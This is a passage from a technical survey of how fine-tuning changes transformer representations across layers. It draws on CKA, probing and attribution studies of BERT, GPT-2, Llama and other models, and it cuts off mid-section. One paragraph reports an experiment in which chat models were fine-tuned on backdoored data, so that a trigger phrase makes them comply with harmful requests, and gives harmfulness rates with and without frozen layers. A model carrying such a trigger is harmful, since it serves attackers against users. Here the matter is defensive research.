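Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, compared BERT with GPT-2 and T5. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI model that predicts the next word, as current models do. T5 is a Google model with one stack of layers for reading text and another for writing it. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, CKA fell towards the later layers in all three models. GPT-2's last layers changed more than BERT's, but fewer of its layers changed. T5 changed more than BERT overall.

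Neerudu and colleagues describe computing CKA from 100 sentences using 768-dimensional vectors. So few inputs can make models look more alike than they are. That would make the absolute scores unreliable, but it would not by itself make them decline from the early layers to the late ones.

The most recent evidence comes from Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion weights, on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets per task. In every case, the representations changed most, as measured by CKA between the base and fine-tuned models, in about the last tenth of the layers, or roughly the last three of Llama-2-7B's 32.

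The size of these changes is less clear. Li and colleagues describe them as "in the order of 0.7 to 0.9", which could refer to the CKA scores or to the drop from 1. Scores in that range would mean that the late layers still broadly resemble the base model's, whereas drops that large would leave little similarity.

Li and colleagues also applied each model's output matrix to its intermediate hidden states, a technique called the logit lens, to see how early the correct answer appeared. Early layers did badly both before and after fine-tuning, and most of the improvement came in the later layers. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's core capabilities unchanged. The logit lens can't support that conclusion, because it detects only information that is already in a form the output matrix can decode. An early layer could change a lot without affecting the result. The CKA curves don't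 have this limitation, so they are better evidence that the early layers change less.

Fine-tuning changed attention patterns (how much each token draws on each of the others) far more in Llama-3.2-1B than in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models need less adjustment. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The two models come from different generations, and the smaller one was trained for three passes through both the sentiment and translation data, while the larger one was trained for two passes through the sentiment data and one through the translation data.

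### Why the last layers change more

Some of the pattern follows from the sum at the start of this section. Differences accumulate as the hidden state moves up the network, so even if fine-tuning changed every layer by a similar amount, the top layers would probably look the most different. Similarity needn't decline steadily, though, because later layers can cancel earlier differences or add a large component that both models share.

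Merchant and colleagues suggest closeness to the loss as another cause. Training works backwards from the model's errors, and the signal can weaken on its way down, leaving the lower layers with smaller corrections. This can't be the whole explanation, because in their own results the same network, trained in the same general way, changed from layer 4 or 5 when fine-tuned for parsing. The training algorithm is another reason for doubt. These studies mostly used Adam, which divides each weight's correction by a running estimate of that correction's usual size, so a weight with consistently small corrections can still move about as far as one with large corrections.

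Output format is probably a bigger factor. The last layers of a pre-trained model prepare to predict a word, which a model no longer needs to do once it must produce a yes-or-no label or mark the start and end of an answer. This fits the finding by Phang and colleagues that the late block matches nothing in the base model. It also fits the T5 results from Neerudu and colleagues, who measured only the encoder. The encoder's last layer passes its results to the decoder instead of making a prediction, and on some datasets similarity to the base model rose again at that layer.

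The last layers changed most in the models that Li and colleagues studied, even though the models kept their original output format. However, the models had to produce different words. A model that has learned to answer an English sentence in French, or a review with a one-word label, must favour different words from those that would normally come next. Adjusting the last few layers may be enough for that, even if the way the model represents the sentence's meaning stays the same. A large change in these layers is therefore weaker evidence that fine-tuning alters meaning than its size suggests, because much of it may affect how the model expresses an answer.

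### Critical layers in the middle

Liu and colleagues looked for the layers that matter most to fine-tuning by undoing part of it. They fine-tuned five chat models, from the Llama and Phi families, on five datasets each. Then they reset five neighbouring layers at a time to their weights from before fine-tuning and measured how much the loss on test data rose. They call a layer critical if resetting the group centred on it raises the loss sharply.

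In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the critical layers were near the middle. Which layers were critical depended much more on the model than on the fine-tuning data. For each of the five models, the rank correlation between the layer orderings for different datasets averaged between 0.61 and 0.87, while different models fine-tuned on the same dataset had visibly different profiles.

Liu and colleagues found that they could predict the critical layers before any fine-tuning by looking for where the original chat model's hidden states changed sharply from one layer to the next. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these sharp changes occurred between layers 8 and 14, and the hidden states changed little from layer to layer after layer 15. The more a layer differed from its neighbours, the more the loss rose when the researchers restored that layer's weights from before fine-tuning. The rank correlation between similarity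 to neighbours and rise in loss was between −0.84 and −0.88 for this model, and −0.51 to −0.97 for the other Llama chat models.

The prediction failed for the base model (Llama-2-7B before chat training), where correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. The rule therefore holds for further fine-tuning of an assistant, but there is no good reason to apply it to the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

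Liu and colleagues describe critical layers as the ones that fine-tuning modifies most, but they measured how much undoing a change harms the model, not the size of the change. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that the last layers change most. Undoing a small change in the middle of a network can do a lot of harm if later layers build on it, while undoing a large change near the top can do little harm if it repeats what earlier layers have already settled. Their method is also poorly suited to detecting effects specific to the end of the network. To keep every group at five layers, they never centred one on the first two or last two layers, and the last three or so are where Li and colleagues found the largest changes in a model of this depth.

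Results for BERT and Llama-2-7B-Chat conflict over which layers are worth training. Merchant and colleagues found that training only the top few layers of BERT was enough for MNLI. Liu and colleagues found that training five critical layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced the loss faster than training the five layers that differed least from their neighbours, and came close to training the whole model. Neighbouring layers in this model barely differ after layer 15, so the five that did worse were probably mostly in its second half. The conflict may reflect a difference between BERT and chat models, or between classifying sentence pairs and writing answers. The Llama comparison also covered only the first 50 training steps, so the late layers might have caught up with more training.

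Freezing critical layers during fine-tuning could improve safety. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on data containing a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. GPT-4 gave the worst score for harmfulness to 35 percent of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing five non-critical layers cut this to 17.7 percent, and freezing five critical ones cut it to 9 percent. This protects only developers who fine-tune on data they don't fully trust, because an attacker who controls the training could leave every layer unfrozen.

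### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Li and colleagues found that how much a layer changes is only weakly related to its causal importance for the task, which is the main objection to drawing strong conclusions from layer-by-layer change. They measured importance with edge attribution patching, where an edge is a connection that carries the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one.

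The method needs two versions of each input. One is the original, and the other lacks the information that the task depends on. For sentiment, Li and colleagues masked the words that carried the sentiment. For question answering they masked the answer in the passage, and for translation they masked the whole English sentence. They also needed a measure of success, for which they used the gap between the model's score for the correct output and its score for the best wrong one. The importance of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is then

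$$S_{u\to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{a_v} L \cdot \Delta a_v\right]\right|$$

Here $\Delta a_v$ is how much $v$'s input changes when $u$ receives the corrupted text, $\nabla_{a_v} L$ is how sensitive the success measure $L$ is to that input, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. For instance, if the input shifts by 0.3 and $L$ changes by 2 for each unit of shift, the estimated effect is 0.6. This is a straight-line approximation to the effect of actually patching the edge. It is faster than patching because it scores all the edges together instead of running the model again for each one.

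Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each task and added up the scores in each layer. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, and many contributed almost nothing. Attention patterns changed much more evenly across layers, and the layers where they changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges.

Keeping only the top 400 edges and setting the rest to zero preserved at least 90 percent of performance. Patching the top 400 with activations from the corrupted input cut performance by 79 to 86 percent, depending on the model and task, compared with 44 to 67 percent for 400 edges chosen at random. So the method does find edges that matter more than average. But the random-edge results are hard to reconcile with the first result. If the top 400 edges are enough to preserve 90 percent of performance, corrupting 400 random ones shouldn't usually remove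 half of it. Performance may depend on many more edges than the first result implies.

The claim of a weak relationship has other limits. Li and colleagues base it on a visual comparison of layers and give no correlation coefficient. They compare importance with changes in attention and show the CKA curves separately, so they don't directly test whether the layers whose representations changed most are the important ones. Their models are also small by current standards, and none of the tasks involves extended reasoning.

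The finding, if it is right, shouldn't be surprising, because edge attribution patching measures everything the fine-tuned model relies on, including what it inherited from pre-training. A layer that already recognised sentiment in the base model could be essential to the task and hardly change. Finding out which changes matter requires undoing them, as Liu and colleagues did. The objection still holds against anyone who treats a large drop in CKA as evidence that fine-tuning has rebuilt the mechanisms for a task. It doesn't count against the view that fine-tuning mostly reuses what pre-training built, which becomes more plausible if important layers often change little.

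### When two tasks share components

Li and colleagues also asked whether tasks that rely on the same components help or harm each other. Fine-tuning on one task generally made the model worse at a different kind of task, and the loss tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their top 400 edges. Shared edges didn't have a fixed effect, though, as some of the results for Llama-3.2-1B show:

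| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Shared top edges | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (sentiment) | Film reviews (sentiment) | 39.75% | +52.2% |
| SQuAD (questions) | CoQA (questions) | 30.75% | +197.7% |
| Film reviews (sentiment) | Tatoeba (translation) | 34.25% | −99.0% |
| KDE4 (translation) | Film reviews (sentiment) | 34.50% | −13.8% |

The last two rows have almost the same overlap, but one shows a near-total loss and the other a fairly mild one. Task similarity matters more than the number of shared edges. A translation model that has learned to answer every input with a sentiment label will fail at translation even if its representation of English has barely changed.

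Li and colleagues tested whether the shared components cause the harm by freezing them and fine-tuning the rest of the model. In all nine combinations they tried across Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, performance on the second task was 2 to 84 percent better than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the experiment lacks an important control. Freezing an equal number of other components might also have helped, because freezing any large part of a model limits how much it can change. They also report only the gain on the second task, so it is unclear how much freezing held back learning on the first.

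### Does it matter which weights change?

If a model could learn a task only in particular layers or components, training an arbitrary set of weights should fail. Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *SliceFine*. They trained only a thin slice of each weight matrix, a few neighbouring rows or columns, and froze the rest. Every few hundred steps they froze the old slice as it was and moved to a new one. They call the number of rows or columns the slice's rank, which is different from the rank of a LoRA adapter.

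A Llama 3 model fine-tuned with slices of rank 5 averaged 82.1 percent on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 80.3 percent for LoRA, which trained twice as many weights. Slices a single row wide reached 81.5 percent with less than a sixth as many weights as LoRA. In separate tests with fixed slices, the choice of position changed the result by at most about one percentage point. Slices made of the weights that a pruning method rated least important worked as well as slices made of the weights it rated most important.

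Kowsher and colleagues argue that this happens because pre-training has already arranged the model's representations along the directions that new tasks need, so almost any slice can use them. They predict that unfamiliar tasks will need wider slices. They measure the model's readiness by how much of the variance lies in a few directions, and assume those directions are the useful ones. That assumption is doubtful, because earlier tests of CKA showed that directions with little variance can matter a good deal. The experimental result doesn't depend on the theory, however. It concerns positions within a matrix, and the slices were spread over many layers, so some layers could still be better places to learn than others. The result suggests that many different small changes to the weights can teach a model the same task, and that the changes made by any one fine-tuning run reflect the training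 method as well as what the task requires.

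## Does the information learned in pre-training survive?

After ordinary fine-tuning, probes can usually still recover what pre-training taught a model about grammar and word meaning. The probes may need retraining, and in some models they succeed only in the lower layers. The most detailed evidence comes from 2020 and 2021 studies of BERT and related models. A 2026 test on larger models found even less change, but it used much lighter fine-tuning.

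### Eight linguistic properties in BERT

Merchant and colleagues trained probes for eight properties on base BERT and on the versions they had fine-tuned for MNLI, SQuAD and parsing. Each probe was a small neural network that labelled words or phrases from frozen hidden states. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the probe's labels that are right with the share of the true labels that it finds. Apart from the first column of scores, the numbers are changes from base BERT:

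| Property | Base BERT | Vectors without context | Random weights | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.53 | −8.99 | −13.61 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Constituents (types of phrase) | 84.35 | −24.13 | −12.88 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 95.45 | −15.57 | −18.19 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Named entities | 96.19 | −6.56 | −9.97 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 |
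| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 92.87 | −13.57 | −15.04 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Coreference (same thing or not) | 95.72 | −5.82 | −6.15 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Proto-roles (such as acting on purpose) | 84.61 | −6.56 | −12.21 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 |
| Relations (such as cause and effect) | 79.50 | −20.68 | −40.53 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

Scores fell in 21 of the 24 comparisons. Merchant and colleagues describe the typical drop as 0.5 to 2 points, and two-thirds of the drops were under one point. They call these effects comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was about 0.7 points. That is fair for most of the comparisons, but four of the drops were more than two points. Random variation should also have raised scores about as often as it lowered them, so fine-tuning probably removed a little information or made it slightly harder to extract.

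The losses are still small compared with what pre-training contributed. The largest proportional loss was on semantic roles after fine-tuning on SQuAD, where the model lost 2.90 points of its 13.57-point advantage over the nearer of the two baselines, or about a fifth.

The changes depend partly on the fine-tuning task. Training BERT to parse raised its probe score for constituents by more than four points but lowered its scores most on relations, coreference and proto-roles, which depend more on meaning. Fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered scores most on dependencies and semantic roles.

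Merchant and colleagues also used a structural probe, which tests whether the geometry of the hidden states matches the sentence's grammatical tree. It learns a matrix $B$ such that, for any two words $i$ and $j$,

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx \text{number of steps between } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the tree}$$

After fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD, the match was slightly worse, mainly in the final layer. The drop was larger for rebuilding the whole tree from the distances than for checking whether the distances were in roughly the right order. A small error in distance can attach a word to the wrong neighbour while barely affecting the overall order, so this result is more consistent with syntactic information becoming slightly less precise than with it being lost. After fine-tuning on parsing, the probe's results improved from as early as layer 5.

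### Telling a move from an erasure

All these probes were trained afresh on each model, so they can't show whether a property stayed in the same place in the model's representations. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) used both probes trained before fine-tuning and new ones trained afterwards. The probes tested whether BERT's hidden states encode what kind of thing a word refers to in its context. "Apple", for instance, refers to an organisation in a sentence about shares and a food in a sentence about juice. The study used 34 such classes, including person, location and disease, and trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each on labelled Wikipedia text.

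They then fine-tuned BERT and applied the old probes, trained on base BERT, to the fine-tuned model's hidden states. They also trained new probes on those hidden states. If only the new probes can recover some information, the fine-tuned model still contains it but encodes it differently.

Fine-tuning for part-of-speech tagging gave the clearest result. At layer 11, the old probes' F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.835 on base BERT to 0.072, which on its own would look like near-total erasure. New probes scored 0.735. The apparent loss therefore splits into two parts:

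$$\underbrace{0.835-0.072}_{0.763} = \underbrace{(0.735-0.072)}_{0.663\ \text{recovered by retraining}} + \underbrace{(0.835-0.735)}_{0.100\ \text{not recovered}}$$

About 87 percent of the drop came from hidden states that had moved away from where the old probes expected them.

In the lower layers, even the old probes did about as well as on base BERT. Fine-tuning to detect paraphrases lowered the old probes' scores less than part-of-speech training did, and new probes scored slightly higher than on the base model. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because paraphrase training uses only the final state of the special first token, whereas part-of-speech training uses that of every word, and the probes take the words' states as input. Named-entity recognition, another word-level task, also lowered the old probes' scores more than paraphrase or sentiment training did. New probes recovered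 nearly all of the loss after entity and sentiment training.

Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning preserves pre-trained knowledge well overstates how much survives at layer 11 of the part-of-speech model. At that layer, base BERT scored only about 0.16 higher than a simple baseline that averages the context-free vectors of all the words in the sentence, and the unrecovered 0.100 is more than half of that advantage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that because a hidden state has a fixed size, carrying more syntax up to the top layers may have crowded out some of the meaning. The lower layers still had the information, so the model as a whole had not lost it.

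### Larger losses in BERT's relatives

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT with probes that classify whole sentences (*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, 2020). One probe detects whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, another whether a noun or verb doesn't belong, and a third whether the two halves of a compound sentence are in the wrong order.

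A sentence has many hidden states, so they had to choose what to give the probe. They tried the state of the special first token and the average over all tokens. The choice made a large difference, as the results for swapped words in layers 7 to 12 show. CoLA is a task in which the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, and SST-2 is sentiment classification. The numbers are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

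| Model | After CoLA, first token | After CoLA, average | After SST-2, first token | After SST-2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Fine-tuning on CoLA also moved information between tokens, mostly by gathering what the models already had about word order into the first token, which the classifier uses. Probing only that token would suggest that the models had learned a good deal about word order from CoLA, but the untuned models already did about as well when the probe read the average over all tokens.

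The losses after sentiment training are harder to explain away, because they remain when the probe uses the average. Swapping two neighbouring words usually doesn't change a review's sentiment, so the task requires little information about word order. The loss can also be larger with the average than with the first token. After sentiment training, the probe's accuracy at detecting reversed clauses in RoBERTa fell by 0.63 points with the first token and 3.83 with the average. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that a change in a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model has gained or lost linguistic knowledge.

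Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, found much larger drops. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks, then trained a linear probe on each layer to predict parts of speech, phrase boundaries and word-level meaning tags. BERT mostly kept this information up to layer 9, in line with Merchant and colleagues' findings. In RoBERTa and XLNet, accuracy began to fall around layer 5, and in the upper layers it dropped by more than 35 percent in RoBERTa and more than 70 percent in XLNet.

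Even so, the best layer of each fine-tuned model came within 2 percent of the original's accuracy. The models still computed a word's part of speech in earlier layers, but a linear probe could no longer read it from the upper ones. RoBERTa's losses occur in roughly the same region where Phang and colleagues found a block of late layers that resembled none of the base model's. Part of the reason may be that these older models rescale the running total of layer outputs after every addition, so a large new component shrinks whatever was there before. Most current models rescale only the copy that each layer reads, which may make them less prone to this loss.

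Durrani and colleagues also looked at individual neurons, meaning single positions in a layer's hidden state. They ranked every neuron by how much it contributed to the part-of-speech probe. In the original XLNet, a probe using only the lowest-ranked 5 percent of neurons reached 91.2 percent accuracy, so the information was highly redundant. After fine-tuning on QNLI, a task of matching questions to sentences that answer them, that accuracy fell to 10.3 percent, while accuracy with the top 5 percent fell only from 96.5 to 94.7 percent. In BERT, accuracy with the lowest-ranked neurons fell by at most a point on any task. A fine-tuned model can therefore lose most of its redundant copies of a property while an ordinary probe's score hardly changes. That could matter if the model is fine-tuned again, since fewer copies remain.

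The task also mattered. The upper layers kept more grammatical information after training on sentence similarity, paraphrase and RTE (a small entailment dataset) than after sentiment, QNLI and MNLI. Durrani and colleagues take this to mean that the first three tasks rely more on linguistic knowledge. A simpler explanation may be the amount of training. The first three datasets have only a few thousand examples each, while the other three have tens or hundreds of thousands, so with identical settings for every task, the models that lost the most probably also trained for far longer. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

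Removing layers gave indirect evidence that the lower ones matter. RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy fell from 86.4 to 84.4 percent without its top six layers, and to 61.6 percent without its bottom six. BERT's fell to 81.2 and 78.4 percent, respectively. Durrani and colleagues argue that removing the bottom layers hurts RoBERTa's accuracy more because its linguistic information is concentrated lower down. But the removal also gives the upper layers inputs unlike those they received in pre-training, so missing linguistic information may not explain the whole drop.

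### Tests from 2026

In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) applied an old-probe test to seven open models with roughly 7 to 16 billion weights. They had a language model write about 24 paraphrases and 21 altered versions of each of 1,400 sentences. Each alteration changed an entity, attribute, relation, negation, quantity, time or intent.

For each model, they learned 256 directions, called atoms, in one layer's representation space. They chose directions along which the hidden state moves when a sentence's meaning changes but stays fairly still when the sentence is paraphrased. A sentence's "signature" is its hidden state's position along all 256 atoms. They trained a classifier to identify the type of alteration from the original model's signatures, then applied it without retraining to two modified versions of the same model.

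Falcon3-7B's accuracy fell the most, from 0.857 to 0.850 after fine-tuning and to 0.853 after distillation. The other six models' accuracy changed by 0.01 or less, and sometimes rose. Random guessing among seven equally common types would score about 0.14. By the logic of the BERT experiment, these results are stronger evidence than a retrained probe could give, because the information is still in the same coordinates.

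The fine-tuning was very light, however. It used LoRA with a rank of 8, mostly on two of the matrices in each attention layer, and ran for 300 steps of 32 examples each, just under one pass through the 10,000 instruction-following examples. In the distillation, the teacher was the unmodified model and the student had the same architecture. Half of the training objective rewarded matching the teacher's outputs, which directly discourages change. Five of the seven starting models were already instruction-tuned or chat versions. The test shows that a little more instruction training leaves these distinctions in place, but it is much weaker evidence about the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

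Ahtesham and Zhong's choice of layers also makes a finding of stability more likely. They used layers between 12 and 20, which exclude the last few layers, where fine-tuning changes representations most. The classifier appears to receive only the altered sentence's signature, without the original for comparison. It could do well partly by detecting a "not", a number or a date, in which case the experiment would be a test of fairly superficial information.

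Within those limits, the results for Mistral show that a model's hidden states can change a lot while preserving a particular distinction. The average cosine between Mistral's hidden states before and after fine-tuning was 0.770, the lowest of the seven models, yet the classifier's accuracy on the seven-way classification went from 0.849 to 0.852. A separate classifier could tell which of the three versions of Mistral had produced a signature 98.6 percent of the time, so the changes from fine-tuning were easy to detect but mostly did not affect the seven-way classification.

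This stability did not depend on the learned directions. The full hidden states and a standard compression method, principal component analysis, gave similar results in most models. The exception was Falcon, where accuracy on the full hidden states fell from 0.880 to 0.851 after fine-tuning. Ahtesham and Zhong did not report a retrained classifier for the modified models, so it is unclear whether that information moved or weakened.

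The semantic-role study by Griffiths and Musolesi offers evidence on how much pre-trained information there was to preserve. Across their four small models, the frozen pre-trained model's lead over an untrained one grew from about 12 F1 points in the smallest to 19 in the largest. The further gain from full fine-tuning grew faster, from 8 points to 21, so the share of the achievable gain that came from pre-training fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

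Even these figures may overstate what the pre-trained layers held, because the "frozen" models could still adjust their token embeddings. Griffiths and Musolesi therefore ran a stricter test that froze everything except the output head and the vector for a separator token. Pre-training's lead shrank to 2.7 points in the second-largest model and 3.6 in the largest, and the two smallest showed no significant lead. This test probably understates the true figure, because it forces all the adaptation through one token.

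Full fine-tuning also changed these models a lot, with CKA to the pre-trained version falling to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers. The study is evidence that fine-tuning itself can supply a large part of an ability, at least in models this small. But it measures how well the models learned semantic roles and doesn't check whether they forgot anything else, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim that older information survives.

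### What a surviving probe score proves

A good probe score on a layer of a fine-tuned model shows that fine-tuning has not erased the information from that layer. It also suggests that the model could learn to use the information with further training, without relearning it from scratch, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

But the model may not use the information. Earlier studies found that entailment models take shortcuts, such as relying on word overlap. Such a model may decide that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge" because the words are the same. Yet after MNLI training, the semantic-role probe's score fell by only 0.36 points, so the hidden states still contained the information about who thanked whom that the model would need to avoid this mistake.

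Information that a task doesn't use can survive fine-tuning because training scores only the output, so it doesn't directly penalise distinctions that have no effect on the output. Such a distinction may disappear only if its space is used for something else or another change happens to interfere with it. A small drop in a probe's score may therefore reflect how little the task disturbed a property, and isn't evidence that the task depends on that property. The same problem affects Durrani and colleagues' claim that tasks which preserve grammar in the upper layers must rely on it. They acknowledge that establishing what the models use would require a causal analysis.

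Griffiths and Musolesi trained a small output head on GPT-2 to find semantic roles, without fine-tuning the model itself. They then switched off neurons that respond selectively to agents, the people or things performing an action. The score for agents fell by 9.4 points in the version with 124 million weights, but by only 0.8 points in the version with 355 million, which is about the size of the run-to-run variation. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect in either version. So in the larger model, neurons that clearly carry information about agents were hardly needed even for finding agents, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

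Probes also test only labelled distinctions. One of the 34 classes in the study by Zhao and colleagues is "living thing", which covers both larches and oaks. If fine-tuning had given all trees the same representation, the probe could have scored just as well as before.

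## How do distances and clusters of meaning move?

Fine-tuning can change which meanings lie close together even when a retrained probe scores as well as before. It might stretch the axes the task needs, so that praise and criticism move apart. It might merge categories the task doesn't need to distinguish, such as nouns and verbs. Or it might reorder neighbours, so that a word's nearest neighbours differ from those in the base model. As the toy sheet showed, stretching can itself reorder neighbours, and of these three changes only merging loses information.

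The evidence for stretching is strong, at least in classifiers built on BERT. Neighbours also change a good deal in those models' upper layers. Distinctions that the task ignores often shrink, but there is little evidence that they disappear. There is less evidence for modern assistants, and much of it comes from the models' answers instead of their hidden states.

### How BERT separates its labels

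Zhou and Srikumar (2021) gave the most detailed early account in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*. They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from 4 million to 110 million weights, on five tasks: part-of-speech tagging, identifying grammatical relations, sorting questions into 50 types, and two ways of classifying what a preposition means ("in" can introduce a place or a time, for instance).

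They described the region that each label occupies using DirectProbe, a method that groups the hidden states of labelled examples into clusters. Each cluster contains only one label, and the clusters' convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes that contain all their points) do not overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, flat boundaries can separate the labels. If there are more clusters than labels, at least one label occupies several regions with other labels in between.

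In the smallest model's last layer, the parts of speech formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. The question types went from 399 clusters to 51, one more than the number of labels. So where the labels were not yet linearly separable, fine-tuning brought each label's scattered regions together. This made question types much easier to predict, raising the accuracy of a newly trained probe by 16 points. Accuracy on parts of speech rose by less than one point, probably because the probe was a small neural network that could already handle scattered regions.

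In the largest model, the labels of every task except question types were linearly separable before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still moved the hidden states, even though training the classifier alone could have separated those labels. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distance between two clusters as the width of the widest flat gap that fits between them. Every label ended up further from its nearest neighbour, although some distances shrank for a while during training. The clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts, so the space did not simply expand uniformly.

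Zhou and Srikumar find this surprising because neither the loss nor the optimiser explicitly requires it. But the loss encourages it indirectly, because it keeps falling as the classifier assigns higher probability to correct answers, and wider gaps allow higher probabilities.

Fine-tuning failed to help in one case. On preposition function, one of the two preposition tasks, the 29-million-weight model's probe accuracy fell from 86.3 to 85.1 percent. The layout of the labels in the training examples also became less similar to their layout in the test examples. The correlation between the two sets of distances fell from 0.82 to 0.44, the lowest Zhou and Srikumar report for that model. They suggest that this divergence might explain the failure, but acknowledge that one exception can't establish it. On the other preposition task, the correlation fell to 0.54 and accuracy still rose slightly.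 The divergence does show that some of the new layout is specific to the training examples.

### Do the upper layers keep their layout?

Zhou and Srikumar also compared each layer of the largest model before and after fine-tuning by correlating the pairwise distances between labels. With $n$ labels there are $n(n-1)/2$ distances, so the 40 preposition functions give 780. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers, and they conclude that fine-tuning changes these layers only "slightly" and doesn't rearrange them arbitrarily.

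The second part of that conclusion is better supported than the first. When the correlation is 0.5, the old distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones, so many labels could have new neighbours. The comparison also covers only the labels the model was learning and ignores how examples are arranged within each cluster. It can't show whether fine-tuning on parts of speech changed the distance between "dog" and "bus", since both are nouns.

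In the lower layers, the cluster centres moved much less, and mostly in the same few directions. When all the clusters shift together, the distances between them stay the same. This agrees with the earlier finding that fine-tuning changes BERT's lower layers least.

### What happens to distinctions that a task ignores

If fine-tuning works by widening the gaps between labels, it might narrow gaps that matter only to other tasks. Zhou and Srikumar tested this by fine-tuning the largest BERT on different tasks and then measuring how well it separated the 40 preposition functions:

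| Fine-tuned on | Labels further from their nearest rival | Labels closer to their nearest rival | Average change in distance | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition role (a similar task) | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Parts of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives every preposition the same label, so it rewards the model for drawing them together. All 40 gaps narrowed, and a new probe was 4.5 points less accurate. This is the clearest evidence here that fine-tuning can push towards merging. But the 40 functions were still linearly separable, and the probe still classified 83 percent of the test examples correctly. The task also worked directly against the distinction, whereas most fine-tuning tasks just don't require most distinctions.

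Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, looked for clusters without choosing the labels in advance. They grouped the hidden states of words in context into 600 clusters per layer, before and after fine-tuning. They counted two clusters as matching if at least 95 percent of the words in one also appeared in the other. They studied BERT, ALBERT and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa on sentiment, entailment and hate-speech detection.

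After sentiment training, many clusters in BERT's lower layers still matched the base model's, but in the last layers almost none did, and few corresponded to parts of speech. Across all layers, the share of clusters matching a part of speech fell from 17.6 to 11.2 percent. ALBERT changed far more: its share of clusters matching a type of phrase fell from 32.6 to 8.2 percent, and only its first two or three layers still resembled the base model. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it can't change its upper layers without changing the lower ones.

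In the upper layers of the sentiment models, the linguistic clusters were replaced by clusters of words drawn almost entirely from positive reviews or almost entirely from negative ones. The base models had no such clusters. In a base model, the word "film" might lie near other nouns, while in a sentiment model it might lie near words from reviews with the same verdict. The hate-speech models developed similar clusters, but the entailment models did not, perhaps because entailment depends on how two sentences relate rather than on the tone of individual words.

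When Durrani and colleagues added a word from a negative cluster to the start of a sentence that BERT had classified as positive, the prediction changed about 43 percent of the time. For ALBERT's hate-speech model, adding a word from a toxic cluster changed a non-toxic prediction in up to 91.5 percent of cases. The clusters therefore contain words that strongly influence the output, but this doesn't show that the clusters themselves cause the predictions. Some changes would also be reasonable, since a harsh word makes a review harsher.

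The disappearance of a cluster does not prove that the model has lost the information behind it. Like CKA, the clustering method mostly reflects the largest differences between hidden states, so words may group by sentiment even if smaller differences still encode their parts of speech. The matching rule is also strict, since only about half of BERT's clusters matched even at the embedding layer, before any context enters, although other measures find very little change that low in the network. In the same group's 2021 work, probes could still recover parts of speech from the best layer of each fine-tuned model.

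### The shape of the whole space

Fine-tuning can also change how hidden states spread across the space as a whole. If they spread evenly in all directions, the space is isotropic. In practice, language models' hidden states crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have similar vectors. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, measured this with

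$$I = \frac{\min_u F(u)}{\max_u F(u)}, \qquad F(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{u^\top w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$ and $u$ runs over the principal directions of the space. A score of 1 means that no direction dominates.

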